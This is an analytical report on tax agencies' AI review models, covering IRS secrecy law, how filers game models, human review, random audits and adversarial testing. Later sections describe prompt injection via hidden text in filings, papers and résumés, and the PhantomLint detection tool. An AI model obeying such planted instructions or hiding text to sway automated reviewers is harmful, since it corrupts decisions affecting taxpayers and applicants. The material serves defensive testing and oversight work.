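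Someone outside the agency should also check the published figures. In the 1990s, Sunnyvale, California, was famous for using performance measures to run the city. According to Engstrom and Ho, when its overall index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it abandoned the index. Engstrom and Ho propose having people decide a random set of cases without the model. Courts and the public could then compare the model's results with those decisions, even if the model itself stayed secret.

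### The law behind the IRS's secrecy

The IRS does not disclose its 1969 scoring formula, the Discriminant Index Function. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request federal records, but its Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold records that another statute protects. Congress passed such a statute to protect audit selection methods.

It did so during a lawsuit over computer tapes of tax data. An appeals court had upheld an order to release the tapes, after finding that the government hadn't shown a serious risk that outsiders could identify individual taxpayers from them. The Supreme Court put the order on hold. According to the later ruling in *Long v. United States*, published by Justia, Congress meanwhile added a clause to the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981. The clause was about enforcement, although the argument over the tapes had been about privacy.

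Under the clause, no federal law requires disclosure of the standards the IRS uses to select returns, or the data it uses to set them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. The wording is the same in Justia's *2021 U.S. Code* (2021) and in a copy that CustomsMobile checked for updates in February 2026. The clause removes the duty to disclose but doesn't forbid disclosure. Because it mentions data as well as standards, it probably covers the audit results that the IRS uses to train a newer model.

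The IRS applies the clause to individual scores too. In an email released by the IRS (2019), one of its lawyers advised that the agency would withhold a score even in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over evidence. The Department of Justice's summary of *Grand Marina Invs. v. IRS* (2025) describes the IRS using Exemption 3 to black out scores on a tax transcript. The IRS argued that an unscrupulous taxpayer who understood the method could manipulate a return to get a lower score. It had made a similar argument in the 1980s in *Wilder v. Commissioner*, saying that taxpayers might work out the system from released scores and then file fraudulent returns that scored in the safe range.

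This argument is much stronger for thousands of scores than for one. Suppose the formula multiplied each of 20 lines on a return by a weight, then added the results and a constant. A tax preparer with the returns and scores of 21 clients could usually solve for the 20 weights and the constant. A taxpayer with a single score would have one equation with 21 unknowns, and would learn almost nothing about the formula. The real formula may well be more complicated, but a large preparer could collect far more than 21 scores. If every taxpayer has a right to a score, the IRS can't stop them from pooling the results.

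A second FOIA exemption, 7(E), covers law enforcement techniques and procedures. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition*, it also covers guidelines for investigations if their release could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law. Several rulings listed in another Department of Justice guide require the agency to show that this risk exists.

A judge can test that claim without making the material public. The appeals judge Grasz (2024) describes a case in which T. Keith Fogg asked for blacked-out passages from the Internal Revenue Manual, the handbook for IRS staff. The appeals court ordered the trial judge to read the full text in private, and the trial judge then concluded that the IRS could withhold the passages. Private review works reasonably well for a manual written in English, but a judge would learn much less from reading a file of model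 weights. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that giving such material to judges without technical training does much good.

Secrecy harms a taxpayer less in audit selection than in some other decisions. A high score isn't evidence that the plumber owes tax, and the auditor still has to examine his receipts. US courts also seldom review an agency's choice of whom to investigate. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that models could change this, because a model sets out the agency's priorities in a form a court could examine. The court would then need some access to the model.

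### When publication helps people cheat

The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that decision-makers often overstate the danger of gaming. The plumbers' tax returns partly support this view. If the agency announces that it compares reported wages with employers' records, a plumber with a part-time job can't do much with the information, and he may decide to report the wages. If it announces that it looks at mileage logs, Anna will start keeping one. But if it publishes exactly how much it expects each plumber to claim for vehicle costs, David can copy the figure. Publication helps David most when he can change an input with little effort, the agency can't easily check it, and he couldn't have guessed what the agency expected.

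Gaming also isn't always harmful. Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky treat it as a series of moves and countermoves that can make decisions better or worse. When Ben moved genuine costs to another line, he spared the agency a pointless audit. Engstrom and colleagues mention the more controversial suggestion that lax tax enforcement in the cash economy may redistribute money in a desirable way. However, lax enforcement could be unfair to honest tradespeople who compete with those paid in cash.

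An agency therefore has to weigh how much publication would help honest filers against how much it would help dishonest ones. Suppose a guide to common errors leads 900 people like Anna to drop mistaken deductions of $2,000 each, but also helps 100 people like David get away with false deductions of $9,900 each. Mistaken deductions fall by $1.8 million and successful false ones rise by $990,000, so publishing the guide is worthwhile, but it wouldn't be with 200 people like David. (These numbers are invented too.) Few agencies know the real numbers, though they could publish a guide in some regions first and compare random audit results there with those elsewhere.

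In the Kenyan phone experiment, showing people the formula made the predictions less accurate. But participants couldn't lie about their phone use and faced no penalties, so publishing a tax formula could reduce accuracy by a larger or smaller amount.

### Who should have to justify secrecy?

The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies. Its *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes decisions on individual cases, where the law may require the agency to give reasons, from enforcement, where the risk of gaming can justify telling the public less.

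Four years later, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a report to ACUS, proposed a stricter test for secrecy. The test would let an agency withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm would outweigh the public interest in disclosure. Under the tax statute, harm alone justifies secrecy, so a formula could qualify under the statute and still fail Karanicolas's test. He also points out that the problem is older than AI, since police forces routinely object that disclosing their methods will help criminals.

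One of his reasons is that outsiders find errors that officials miss. When Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate home care, some housebound patients lost much of their help. The patients could see that the results were wrong, but officials and the system's designers insisted it was working as intended. It took a lawsuit to expose the problems.

That case concerned benefits, where Engstrom and colleagues also favour more openness. They suggest that full publication might make sense for disability and veterans' benefits, because errors do great harm and claimants are less likely to game the system. Colombia's poverty score shows the risk of extending this to all benefits. Being able to check the inputs seems to matter more than whether the decision concerns a benefit or a penalty. A disability claim usually rests on medical records, while the Colombian survey relied largely on answers that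 local staff wrote down.

In *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*, adopted on 12 December 2024, ACUS recommends that agencies list on their websites the tools they meaningfully use to investigate or audit, and describe the sources and nature of the data. When an agency notifies someone of an action, such as an audit, it should say whether a tool provided a "meaningful basis" for that action. ACUS also recommends that people have a way to complain.

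The recommendation does not include Karanicolas's test, and it doesn't ask agencies to publish weights, thresholds or error rates. It is advice and defers to existing law, so the IRS can follow it and still keep its formula secret. It also doesn't define "meaningful". If a model suggests three issues and the examiner drops two, the agency and the taxpayer could disagree about whether the model was a meaningful basis for the audit. When the model clears a filing, the agency takes no action and therefore sends no notice, so this kind of disclosure doesn't reveal problems the model missed.

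### Large firms can infer more

Keeping a model secret affects small filers more than large ones. Suppose the tax agency audits 10 percent of the plumbers who claim more than $15,000 in vehicle costs and 5 percent of those who claim less. A plumber who files once a year would have no realistic chance of discovering this from his own audits. A tax preparer with about 430 clients on each side of the line would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in a single year with an ordinary statistical test. If the rates were 6 and 5 percent, the preparer would need more than 8,000 clients on each side, so only the largest chains could do it. (The audit rates are invented.)

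Engstrom and colleagues expect small firms to face more of the enforcement for this reason, but they don't report a case of this happening. They also worry that large firms may welcome a model they expect to game, while people who think the system is rigged against them may stop supporting any government use of technology.

Publishing the weights would remove only part of the large firms' advantage. A two-person firm could download them, but would still have to pay someone to interpret them and test its filings. Publication would also help small filers who wanted to cheat, so some of the gain in equality would come from more filers cheating. A plain list of common mistakes and the records an auditor will ask for would be more useful to Anna, and a large tax preparer would learn little from it.

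### What it costs to make a model harder to game

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that agencies make models more complex, change them periodically, add randomness, or rely on inputs that filers can't easily change. They warn that these measures can also make a model harder to understand. Karanicolas argues that an agency that adopts them may be able to publish more of its method, but what it publishes will be less informative.

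A complex model is hard to explain, even to the agency's own staff. SEC technologists told Engstrom and colleagues that enforcement staff were often unmoved when a model simply labelled an adviser "high risk" on the basis of dozens of pages, and wanted to know which passages had led to the label. A complex model may also widen the gap between large and small filers, because only large ones can afford to analyse it. And it does little to stop David, who only has to claim roughly what other plumbers claim.

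Changing the review model periodically makes filers' knowledge of it outdated, but it also makes outside scrutiny outdated. Engstrom and colleagues note that an agency could invite public comment on a model that then changes substantially before the agency starts using it. A taxpayer who appeals two years later needs the version that scored his return, so the agency would have to keep a dated copy of every version and its inputs.

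An agency can explain random audits more easily than random noise in its scores. With noise, two identical returns can get different results, and neither taxpayer will get a satisfying explanation. With a random audit, the agency can truthfully say that it chose the return by lot. It can publish the audit rate and keep the individual choices private.

Publishing the audit rate can improve compliance, because some filers underestimate it. But if the rate is too low to deter violations, filers who see it will learn that violations are worth the risk. An agency with too few auditors therefore has a reason to hide the rate, although the legislature that sets its budget needs to know it.

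Inputs that filers can't readily change, such as the age of a business, are hard to game. But a plumber who learns that the agency flagged his return because his business is new can't do anything about it, and a review based on such inputs gives Anna no credit for starting a mileage log. Such inputs can also lead to discrimination. Engstrom and colleagues note that a model with enough variables can infer race and gender very accurately even if the agency leaves them out. They also cite an IRS refund-fraud system whose use of prison records created a risk of treating some groups worse than others.

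None of these measures is a complete solution. Engstrom and colleagues accept that an agency may sometimes be better off tolerating some gaming in exchange for openness. In other cases, they think it should build no model at all, especially if the alternative is an expensive arms race that doesn't improve the results.

### Checking an evaluation without seeing the model

An outside auditor might be able to confirm that an agency used its approved model without revealing the model to filers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to do this for grant applications, where a language model scores each proposal and a human panel makes the final decision.

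The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct a long file from its code. An agency can therefore publish the hash of its secret scoring instructions and later prove that it used those instructions. The process has five steps:

1. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring criteria, prompt template and software. A public log records the date, so the agency can't quietly change the list later.
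2. When a proposal arrives, software records the hash of the original file. It then removes hidden text and other invisible content, reports anything that looks like prompt injection, and records the hash of the cleaned text.
3. The agency loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that its hardware isolates so that even the operator can't see inside. The processor computes a hash of everything loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
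4. An independent verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the agency's published list. This check is called remote attestation.
5. The model scores the cleaned text. Before the result leaves the protected area, software inside it signs a record containing the result, the time, and the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and the output.

Suppose an applicant receives a score of 61 and suspects that an official lowered it from 71. An auditor can recompute the hash of the output and compare it with the signed record. If the official changed the score, the hashes won't match. If the agency used different scoring criteria, the check in the fourth step will fail.

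A valid record doesn't show that 61 was the right score. Bicakci says a biased model or a badly designed set of criteria would pass every check as long as the agency used it consistently. The guarantee also depends on the processor's manufacturer and on whoever maintains the list of approved hashes. An agency that maintains the list itself has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body.

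The design has two other gaps. The software cleans the proposal outside the protected area, so an auditor checking for missing pages has to repeat the cleaning on the original file. The signed record also doesn't show whether the agency ran the model several times and kept the result it preferred. Bicakci describes no working system and gives no measurements of speed or cost, so it is unclear how practical the design would be for an agency with thousands of proposals.

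Bicakci accepts that applicants could still use funding decisions to infer something about the model. But the design also sends them score reports, which reveal more than a yes or no. A university that submits hundreds of proposals could compare those reports and learn far more than a researcher who submits one.

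## What does human review catch?

A human panel makes the final decision in Bicakci's design for grant applications, and agencies usually promise some human check on their own review models. How well such checks protect against gaming depends on which filings people read and what they see before they decide.

In the earlier invented example of 100,000 filings, the model flagged 4,000 of the 5,000 violations along with 9,500 compliant filings. Suppose 500 of the filers behind those 4,000 violations learn to game the model so that it clears their filings. The model then flags 13,000 filings, of which 3,500 contain violations, and clears 87,000, of which 1,500 contain violations. The agency has 20,000 staff hours, enough for 1,000 full audits of 20 hours each.

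### Four ways to spend the same hours

If staff audit only flagged filings, picked at random from the 13,000, they will find about 270 violations. None will come from the 500 filers who gamed the model, because the model didn't flag their filings. Using better auditors or auditing all 13,000 flagged filings would not change this.

Some gamed filings still reach an auditor, because the IRS starts many audits for reasons other than the score, and a filer who disguised one line of a return may be audited because of another line. But the agency is then relying on luck or on a separate source of information.

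If every result instead needs staff approval, staff have 12 minutes per filing. A person now sees all 500 gamed filings, but each comes with a note that the model has cleared it. David's claim for vehicle costs looks like any other plumber's, and staff can't get his receipts in 12 minutes.

In a blind reading, staff read the filing without seeing the model's result. If each filing takes an hour, they can read 20,000 drawn from the whole pile, including about 100 of the gamed ones. They may notice an evasive paragraph that a summary would have left out. They may also notice hidden text, as a Connecticut judge did when he read a motion on paper. They still can't tell that David has no receipts. The sample has to include flagged filings too, because readers who receive only cleared filings know what the model decided.

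With 1,000 random audits, staff would find about 50 violations, far fewer than by auditing flagged filings. About 5 of the 50 would be gamed. Random auditing is the only one of the four arrangements in which staff would reliably ask David for his records.

| Arrangement | Filings examined | Gamed filings among them | What could expose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit flagged filings only | 1,000 | 0 | Nothing |
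| Approve every result | 100,000 | 500 | Whatever a person notices in 12 minutes |
| Read a sample blind | 20,000 | About 100 | Signs in the document itself |
| Audit at random | 1,000 | About 5 | Missing or false records |

### Why people approve what the model suggests

Karanicolas calls a "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard for high-risk uses such as enforcement, mainly because people tend to defer to automated recommendations. He adds that many of these decisions involve value judgments with no single right answer, so a reviewer may have no clear standard for overruling the model. A review thorough enough to be meaningful could also take as many hours as deciding the case without AI, eliminating the promised savings. For some sensitive decisions, he suggests that agencies might do better to let staff use AI only for research.

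When staff at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services tried a tool that searches for superfluous regulations, a less sensitive task, they complained about the number of false positives and the work of checking them.

Karanicolas describes deference as a general human tendency and doesn't measure it among tax examiners or securities staff, so it's unclear how strong it is in regulatory review. He also cites Jones-Jang and Park, who found that people judge an AI system's failures more leniently because they think it has less control over bad outcomes. If examiners react the same way, they may keep trusting a model after a mistake that would have damaged their trust in a colleague.

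Examiners also get lopsided feedback. Karanicolas gives the example of a model that advises courts on whether to release defendants. If it recommends release and the defendant reoffends, the mistake becomes known, but if it wrongly recommends detention, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done. In tax review, the lenient mistake is the one that tends to stay hidden. An examiner who overrules the AI's clearance and finds nothing has a wasted audit on record, while an examiner who approves a mistaken clearance will probably never hear about it. Approving is therefore both quicker and safer for the examiner's career.

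An agency can't detect this problem by counting how often examiners agree with the model. In the example, 98.3 percent of the cleared filings comply with the rules, so an examiner who approved them all without opening one would nearly always be right. A conscientious examiner would have to read about 58 cleared filings to find one that breaks the rules, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

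A small experiment would be more informative. The agency could take 200 old filings that the model had cleared, including 40 in which auditors later found a violation that was visible in the document, and give them to two groups of randomly assigned examiners. Only one group would see the model's result. If the blind group found 24 of the violations and the other group found 14, the examiners who saw the result would have missed 10 more violations. (These counts are invented.) The test requires past audits of cleared filings, so an agency that has audited only flagged filings can't run it.

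### What 300 clean audits can establish

Suppose an agency audits 300 randomly chosen filings that its model cleared, and finds no violations. If *m* is the share of cleared filings that are misses, the chance of this result is

(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰

If the miss rate *m* is 1 percent, the chance of a clean result is just under 5 percent, and a higher miss rate would make that chance even smaller. The agency can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 1 percent. For *n* clean audits, the upper limit on the miss rate at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

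If the model cleared one million filings, a miss rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 misses. The audits don't show that there are that many, but they can't rule it out. To lower the limit to 1,000 misses, the agency would need about 3,000 clean audits, and to lower it to 100, about 30,000. A single violation among the 300 audits would raise the limit to nearly 1.6 percent, or almost 16,000 misses.

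The calculation also assumes that an auditor who opens a gamed filing will recognise the violation. If *d* is again the chance that an audit detects a violation, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). When auditors detect half of the violations, 300 clean audits are consistent with 20,000 misses in a million. When they detect one in ten, the figure rises to 100,000. If they can't recognise a particular scheme, clean audits provide no evidence of how common it is, however many there are. A random audit would probably expose David, who has no receipts, but it might not expose a firm whose friendly supplier had written false invoices.

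Examiners seem to miss a great deal even in random audits. The IRS estimates unpaid tax by adjusting the results of its National Research Program audits for violations that examiners didn't detect. According to GAO, this adjustment raised the estimate of individual underreporting for tax years 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By those figures, examiners found about 52 percent of the underreported tax. If they also found 52 percent of the violations, which is a strong assumption, the limit after 300 clean audits would be about 19,000 misses in a million.

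The adjustment is a statistical estimate, and GAO found that the IRS had not analysed why examiners missed some violations. Examiners might lack time, training, or access to records that would prove the violation. Each cause would need a different remedy, and more random audits would not fix any of them.

An agency can roughly estimate how many violations its auditors miss by having two of them independently examine the records from the same cases. Suppose one finds 12 violations, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's 12, so the second probably finds about half of all violations. That puts the total at about 20. Together the auditors found 16 different violations, so they both missed about 4. The real total will be higher if some violations are hard for everyone to see, and those in a well-gamed filing are likely to be.

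Training may help reviewers catch manipulation. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) reports that the IRS trains auditors to recognise signs of fraud and that audits play a key role in detecting it. But an auditor who can spot a forged receipt may not know what a filing written to influence a model looks like. GAO estimates that federal tax fraud totals between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, a range that suggests how uncertain the amount of undetected fraud remains.

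### Combining random audits with revenue

Random audits are expensive because most of them find nothing. An agency that wants to raise revenue will audit the filings with the highest scores, but then it learns little about the rest. Henderson and colleagues, in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), used masked audit data from the IRS to look for a way to raise revenue and still learn about the other filings.

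One method treats audit selection as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to choose between playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying others that may be better. The IRS faces a similar choice each year when it selects a batch of returns to audit. The method has to bring in revenue and also produce an unbiased estimate of noncompliance among all taxpayers, meaning an estimate that is right on average.

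An agency can get an unbiased estimate from unequal audit rates if every return has some known chance of an audit. It then counts each result in inverse proportion to that chance. Suppose there are 100 high-risk returns and 900 low-risk ones, and the agency audits 50 of the first group and 9 of the second, choosing at random within each. The high-risk audits find $200,000 in unpaid tax, and the low-risk audits find $9,000, all on one return. Each high-risk audit represents 2 returns and each low-risk audit represents 100, so the estimate for all 1,000 returns is

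2 × $200,000 + 100 × $9,000 = $1.3 million

If the agency scaled up the average of its 59 audits, its estimate would be $3.5 million, which is too high because it audited so many high-risk returns. If it looked only at high-risk returns, it would find $400,000 and miss most of the problem. Gamed returns end up in the low-risk group, so the 9 audits of that group are the agency's only chance of finding them.

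The weakness of the method is that so much depends on 9 audits. If the one that found $9,000 had happened to fall on a compliant return, the estimate would have been $400,000 instead of $1.3 million. The agency can reduce this variance by moving audits between the groups. With 40 high-risk and 19 low-risk audits, each low-risk result would count about 47 times instead of 100, but the agency could expect to collect about $30,000 less. (All of these amounts are invented.)

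Henderson and colleagues report the same trade-off with the IRS data. Their method gave unbiased estimates and collected about as much revenue as other approaches, but with more variance, and an agency can adjust the balance. They also found that approaches better at maximising revenue tended to audit fewer returns that produced no change. A low no-change rate can therefore be a sign that an agency is learning little about the returns it trusts. In 2022 they wrote that the IRS was incorporating this and related research into its selection methods.

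It is unclear how many National Research Program audits the IRS still conducts in 2026. Even when the programme runs normally, its results arrive late. *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* (Holtzblatt, 2026) gives the new deduction for overtime pay as an example. Taxpayers report 99 percent of wages accurately, largely because employers also report them and withhold tax. But Congress waived employers' duty to report overtime for 2025, so taxpayers had to work out the deduction themselves under complicated rules. By 14 April 2026, 25 million filers had claimed it. The Tax Policy Center, where Holtzblatt works, had estimated that only 9 percent of taxpaying households would benefit, and she doubts that differing definitions explain the gap.

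Some of these claims are probably honest mistakes. Random audits could show how many, but Holtzblatt expects no reliable data on compliance before the deduction expires at the end of 2028. A review model trained on past audits would also lack data, since none of those audits cover the deduction. A model that looks for unusual returns would miss an overclaim that is common.

### Fewer auditors and less data

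The IRS has lost many of the people who would do this work. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* on staffing in January 2026 counts 31,273 departures in a year, about 30 percent of the workforce. Those who left included about a third of the revenue agents, who do audits. The agency hired about 2,000 people in the same period. Auditing and collection staff had fallen to 17,517, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

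Audits have fallen too. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, which cites the Taxpayer Advocate Service. CBS News reports that audit revenue dropped 35 percent in fiscal 2025, to $6.5 billion, though part of the revenue drop may reverse as long audits finish. The IRS opened 17 percent more audits of large corporations, but 30 percent fewer of partnerships and 26 percent fewer of people with incomes above $400,000.

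Audits were already rare before these losses. Holtzblatt reports that the share of individual returns audited fell from 1 percent for 2010 to 0.3 percent for 2020.

A shortage of auditors also changes which audits an agency chooses. A former IRS employee speaking at a Brookings (2026) event recalled that when budgets were tight in an earlier period, the agency cut back on complex audits. A larger share of its audits then fell on people with lower incomes, because staff could audit them by mail. Danny Werfel, a former head of the IRS, told Sahadi in *What are your chances of being audited* that AI could also lead to more audits by mail. These audits cover only one or two issues on a return, so if an AI model picks the issues, they will seldom find a false claim that the filer has made look normal.

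The loss of auditors also affects the models. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer audits, the agency may not have enough data on outcomes to train new models or retrain existing ones, for instance when a new tax law changes how people behave. The effect is worst for uncommon schemes. In a hypothetical case where one filer in 1,000 uses a scheme, an agency that randomly audits 3,000 filers would expect to select three who use it, and would have a 5 percent chance of selecting none. If it cut the audits by a third, that chance would rise to almost 14 percent. If it selected none, the next model would have no example of the scheme to learn from.

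The IRS also lost people who could have noticed a problem in a model. Its research and analytics office told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, about 10 percent of its staff. Most of them had directly designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The agency later rehired some of the people it had dismissed but moved many of them to other work. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors.

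In February 2026 the IRS reintroduced independent expert reviews of its high-impact AI tools. These reviews could help if the IRS has enough experts, but GAO found that the agency had neither identified the skills it needed nor planned how to replace those it had lost. The IRS agreed with GAO's recommendation to do both.

The Treasury has presented AI as a way to make up for lost staff. Barry Johnson, who used to oversee the IRS's use of AI, told Sahadi that he doesn't think it can, because an audit still needs experts who meet taxpayers and go through their records. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns, because there might be nobody to audit the returns it ranked highest.

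### A layered design

An agency can combine these forms of review so that each covers a gap in another. With the same 20,000 hours as before, it might divide the work like this:

| Who reads | What they read | What they see first | What triggers escalation | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 800 flagged filings | The filing and third-party data | Signs that the filer tried to mislead the model | 16,000 |
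| Blind readers | About 900 filings from the whole pile | The page as a person would see it | Two readers would audit a filing that the model cleared | 2,000 |
| Random auditors | 100 cleared filings | The filing, with no score | Any violation | 2,000 |

Examiners would write down the issues they want to pursue before opening the model's list of top issues, because an examiner who starts from the list may never look at a line in the filing that the filer has kept off the list.

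Blind readers would record their decision, then compare the page with the text the software extracted, and look at the model's result last. If a reader would audit a filing that the model cleared, a second person would read it without knowing the first reader's decision. The 2,000 hours cover these readings and up to 50 full audits of filings on which both readers agreed.

The agency would mix the 100 random cases in with the flagged ones it sends to auditors, because an auditor who knows that a case is random may expect to find nothing. Whenever an auditor found a violation in a random case, an analyst would work out why the model had cleared the filing and search for others like it. If the search found more, the agency would audit a larger sample of that group. The analyst's time would be in addition to the 20,000 hours.

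This design doesn't require a person to sign off on every clearance, because a signature after a few minutes' reading adds little protection and misleadingly suggests that a person has judged the filing. It would be more accurate for the agency to say that the model cleared it.

The agency catches fewer violations under this design. It audits 800 flagged filings instead of 1,000, so it finds about 215 violations among them instead of 270. The random audits would find only about 2 more, even if the auditors recognised every violation, and about 98 compliant filers would be audited just to produce the estimate. An agency whose budget depends on recoveries will find the design hard to defend.

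Random auditing is also slow. The 100 random audits have only a 44 percent chance of including at least one of the 500 gamed filings in a given year, rising to 82 percent over three years. If all 300 audits were clean, the agency could estimate that the miss rate was below about 1 percent, but only by assuming that filers had not changed their methods during that time. Blind readings produce results within days, so they give earlier warning of hidden text and misleading prose, but false figures will not be found until the audits.

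Sahadi notes that the IRS has at least three years from the date of filing to open an audit, and longer if it suspects fraud. If a random audit exposes a scheme in the second year, the agency can still reopen other returns that used it, but by the fourth year it may have to show signs of fraud before it can reopen the earliest ones.

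## How can an agency test and harden its review system?

Random audits may take years to expose a scheme that gets past the review model. Adversarial testing, in which authorised testers act as dishonest filers and try to make the model fail, can expose some weaknesses sooner. The testers use old filings and a separate copy of the system, so the tests don't affect anyone's case.

### The order of a test

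1. The agency writes down what the imagined filer knows and can change.
2. It collects filings whose outcomes it already knows, including violations and compliant filings.
3. Independent testers alter the violations to get them past the model.
4. The agency runs the original and altered versions through the whole system and measures the difference.
5. It repairs the weaknesses.
6. New testers, who know about the repair, try again.

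The first step matters because filers differ in what they know and what they can change. David knows the tax form and roughly what other plumbers claim. He can change his figures, wording and attachments, but not the wages that an employer reports. A national tax preparer also knows the results of thousands of past returns, and a bank may have bought the same language model that the agency uses. The agency should also decide how many drafts each imagined filer can try, because someone who can test a hundred drafts will find weaknesses that someone with one attempt won't.

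The known violations should come from random audits if possible. If they come from audits the model selected, the test will include few or none of the violations it misses. Simulated cases can fill some gaps, but they only cover schemes their designers have thought of. FedScoop reports that the IRS already has a tool that generates artificial data to test its processing systems and simulate fraud.

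The testers shouldn't be the people who built the model or a contractor with clients among the filers. Each altered filing must still break the rules and be something a filer could really submit. Testers should also record how much money is at stake, because an alteration that gets a false claim past the model may also make the claim much smaller, as David's did.

### Testing 400 known violations

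Suppose the agency tests 400 known violations. The model flags 320 of them before the testers alter them and 200 afterwards. (All the test results in this example are invented.)

| | Flagged after alteration | Cleared after alteration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 190 | 130 | 320 |
| Cleared before | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The model lost 130 flags and gained 10, so the share of violations it flagged fell by

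(130 − 10) / 400 = 30 percentage points

The standard error of this fall depends only on the filings whose result changed and the total number tested:

√(130 + 10 − (130 − 10)²/400) / 400 = 2.55 percentage points

The 95 percent interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 25 to 35 points. If the agency had tested the two versions on separate sets of 400 filings, the interval would have been about 24 to 36 points. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because each filing serves as its own comparison. But the interval reflects only the random variation in which violations the agency tested, not the skill of the testers, and better testers could cause a much larger fall.

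In the 10 cases that gained a flag, the alteration backfired. A filer who could see the result of each draft would go back to the original in those cases, and the model would flag only 190.

A language model may also change its answer after a trivial edit, so the agency should test a third version of each filing with only a harmless change. If that change removes 14 flags and adds 12, instability explains very little of the fall in flags. If it removes 80 and adds 10, the model is unreliable even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

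The agency also needs to test the repaired model on honest filings, because a model that flagged everything would catch every altered violation. In the earlier example of 100,000 filings, the model flagged 80 percent of the 5,000 violations, as it does here before alteration, and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the 95,000 compliant filings. Suppose a repair means that the model flags 75 percent of altered violations instead of 50 percent, but also raises the false-alarm rate to 14 percent. It would wrongly flag another 3,800 filers. If the agency can audit 1,000 of the flagged filings, chosen at random, it would find this many violations:

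| | Nobody alters their filing | Every violator alters their filing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 296 | 208 |
| After the repair | 231 | 220 |

The repair finds more violations only if at least 87 percent of violators alter their filings. A repair that caught just as many altered violations but raised the false-alarm rate by only 0.1 points would be worthwhile once about 3 percent of violators alter their filings. These comparisons leave out deterrence. Many more people may use a weakness that few use today if the agency leaves it open.

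### Why old attacks make a weak test

An agency could save money by checking each new model against a list of known attacks. This helps confirm that old weaknesses haven't returned. But developers will have repaired the model with those attacks in mind, so a good result is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones.

*Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a US tax shelter called BOSS, short for Bond and Options Sales Strategies, which promoters sold widely until the authorities disallowed it. Auditors changed their checks to detect BOSS, but the new checks missed a variant known as Son of BOSS. The checks would still have passed a test based on the original shelter.

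That is why the sixth step calls for testers who know about the repair. Suppose the repaired model flags 300 of the 400 violations when the agency reuses the old alterations, but only 230 when new testers design alterations to get around the repair. The agency should plan on the lower figure, and even that may be too high if real filers have more time or money than the testers. In the peer-review experiment, rewording one hidden instruction turned a modest effect into a nearly universal one.

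A repair can also completely stop one kind of gaming and do nothing about another, as a minimum sample size did in the simulated platform reports. The agency should therefore report results separately for each kind of alteration, because an average would depend on how many of each kind the testers included.

### Looking for text that people can't see

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool for finding hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. The tool extracts the text in blocks and uses a small model to compare the meaning of each block with ten suspicious phrases. If a block resembles one, the tool makes an image of that part of the page and reads it with character-recognition software. It then looks for words that were in the extracted text but not in the image, and raises an alarm if they overlap with the suspicious ones.

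This method doesn't depend on how someone hid the text, because different hiding techniques produce the same mismatch between the file and the page. Murray made 26 test documents using nine techniques, and the tool found the hidden text in all of them. It also found at least part of the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, and flagged none of 6 documents where the instruction was visible.

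The perfect score on real documents is weaker evidence than it looks because Murray found many of those documents by searching the web for phrases common in hidden instructions, and some of those phrases are on the tool's own list. A document with unusual wording was less likely to turn up in the search or trigger the tool. Murray also did not test the tool against people who knew how it worked and were trying to evade it.

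Murray measured false alarms by running the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML 2025 machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false-alarm rate of 0.092 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.27 percent. The conference organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but the tool found none. Researchers may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed them. Murray doesn't report checking the cleared papers by hand.

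Even a false-alarm rate this low matters when hidden instructions are rare. If they appeared in 1 filing in 1,400, as in the résumé study, 100,000 filings would contain about 71. The tool would also raise about 92 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong even if it found every hidden instruction. Staff could still check the roughly 160 flagged files by hand. Processing time is a bigger problem. The tool took an average of 44 seconds per real document, many of them short CVs, and 68 seconds per conference paper. At 44 seconds each, 100,000 filings would take one 2021 laptop about 51 days, though an agency could divide the work among many computers.

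Correctly detecting a hidden instruction doesn't show why it was put there. One author hid an instruction asking AI reviewers to include a particular phrase. The author wanted to identify reviewers who had used AI, not to get a better review.

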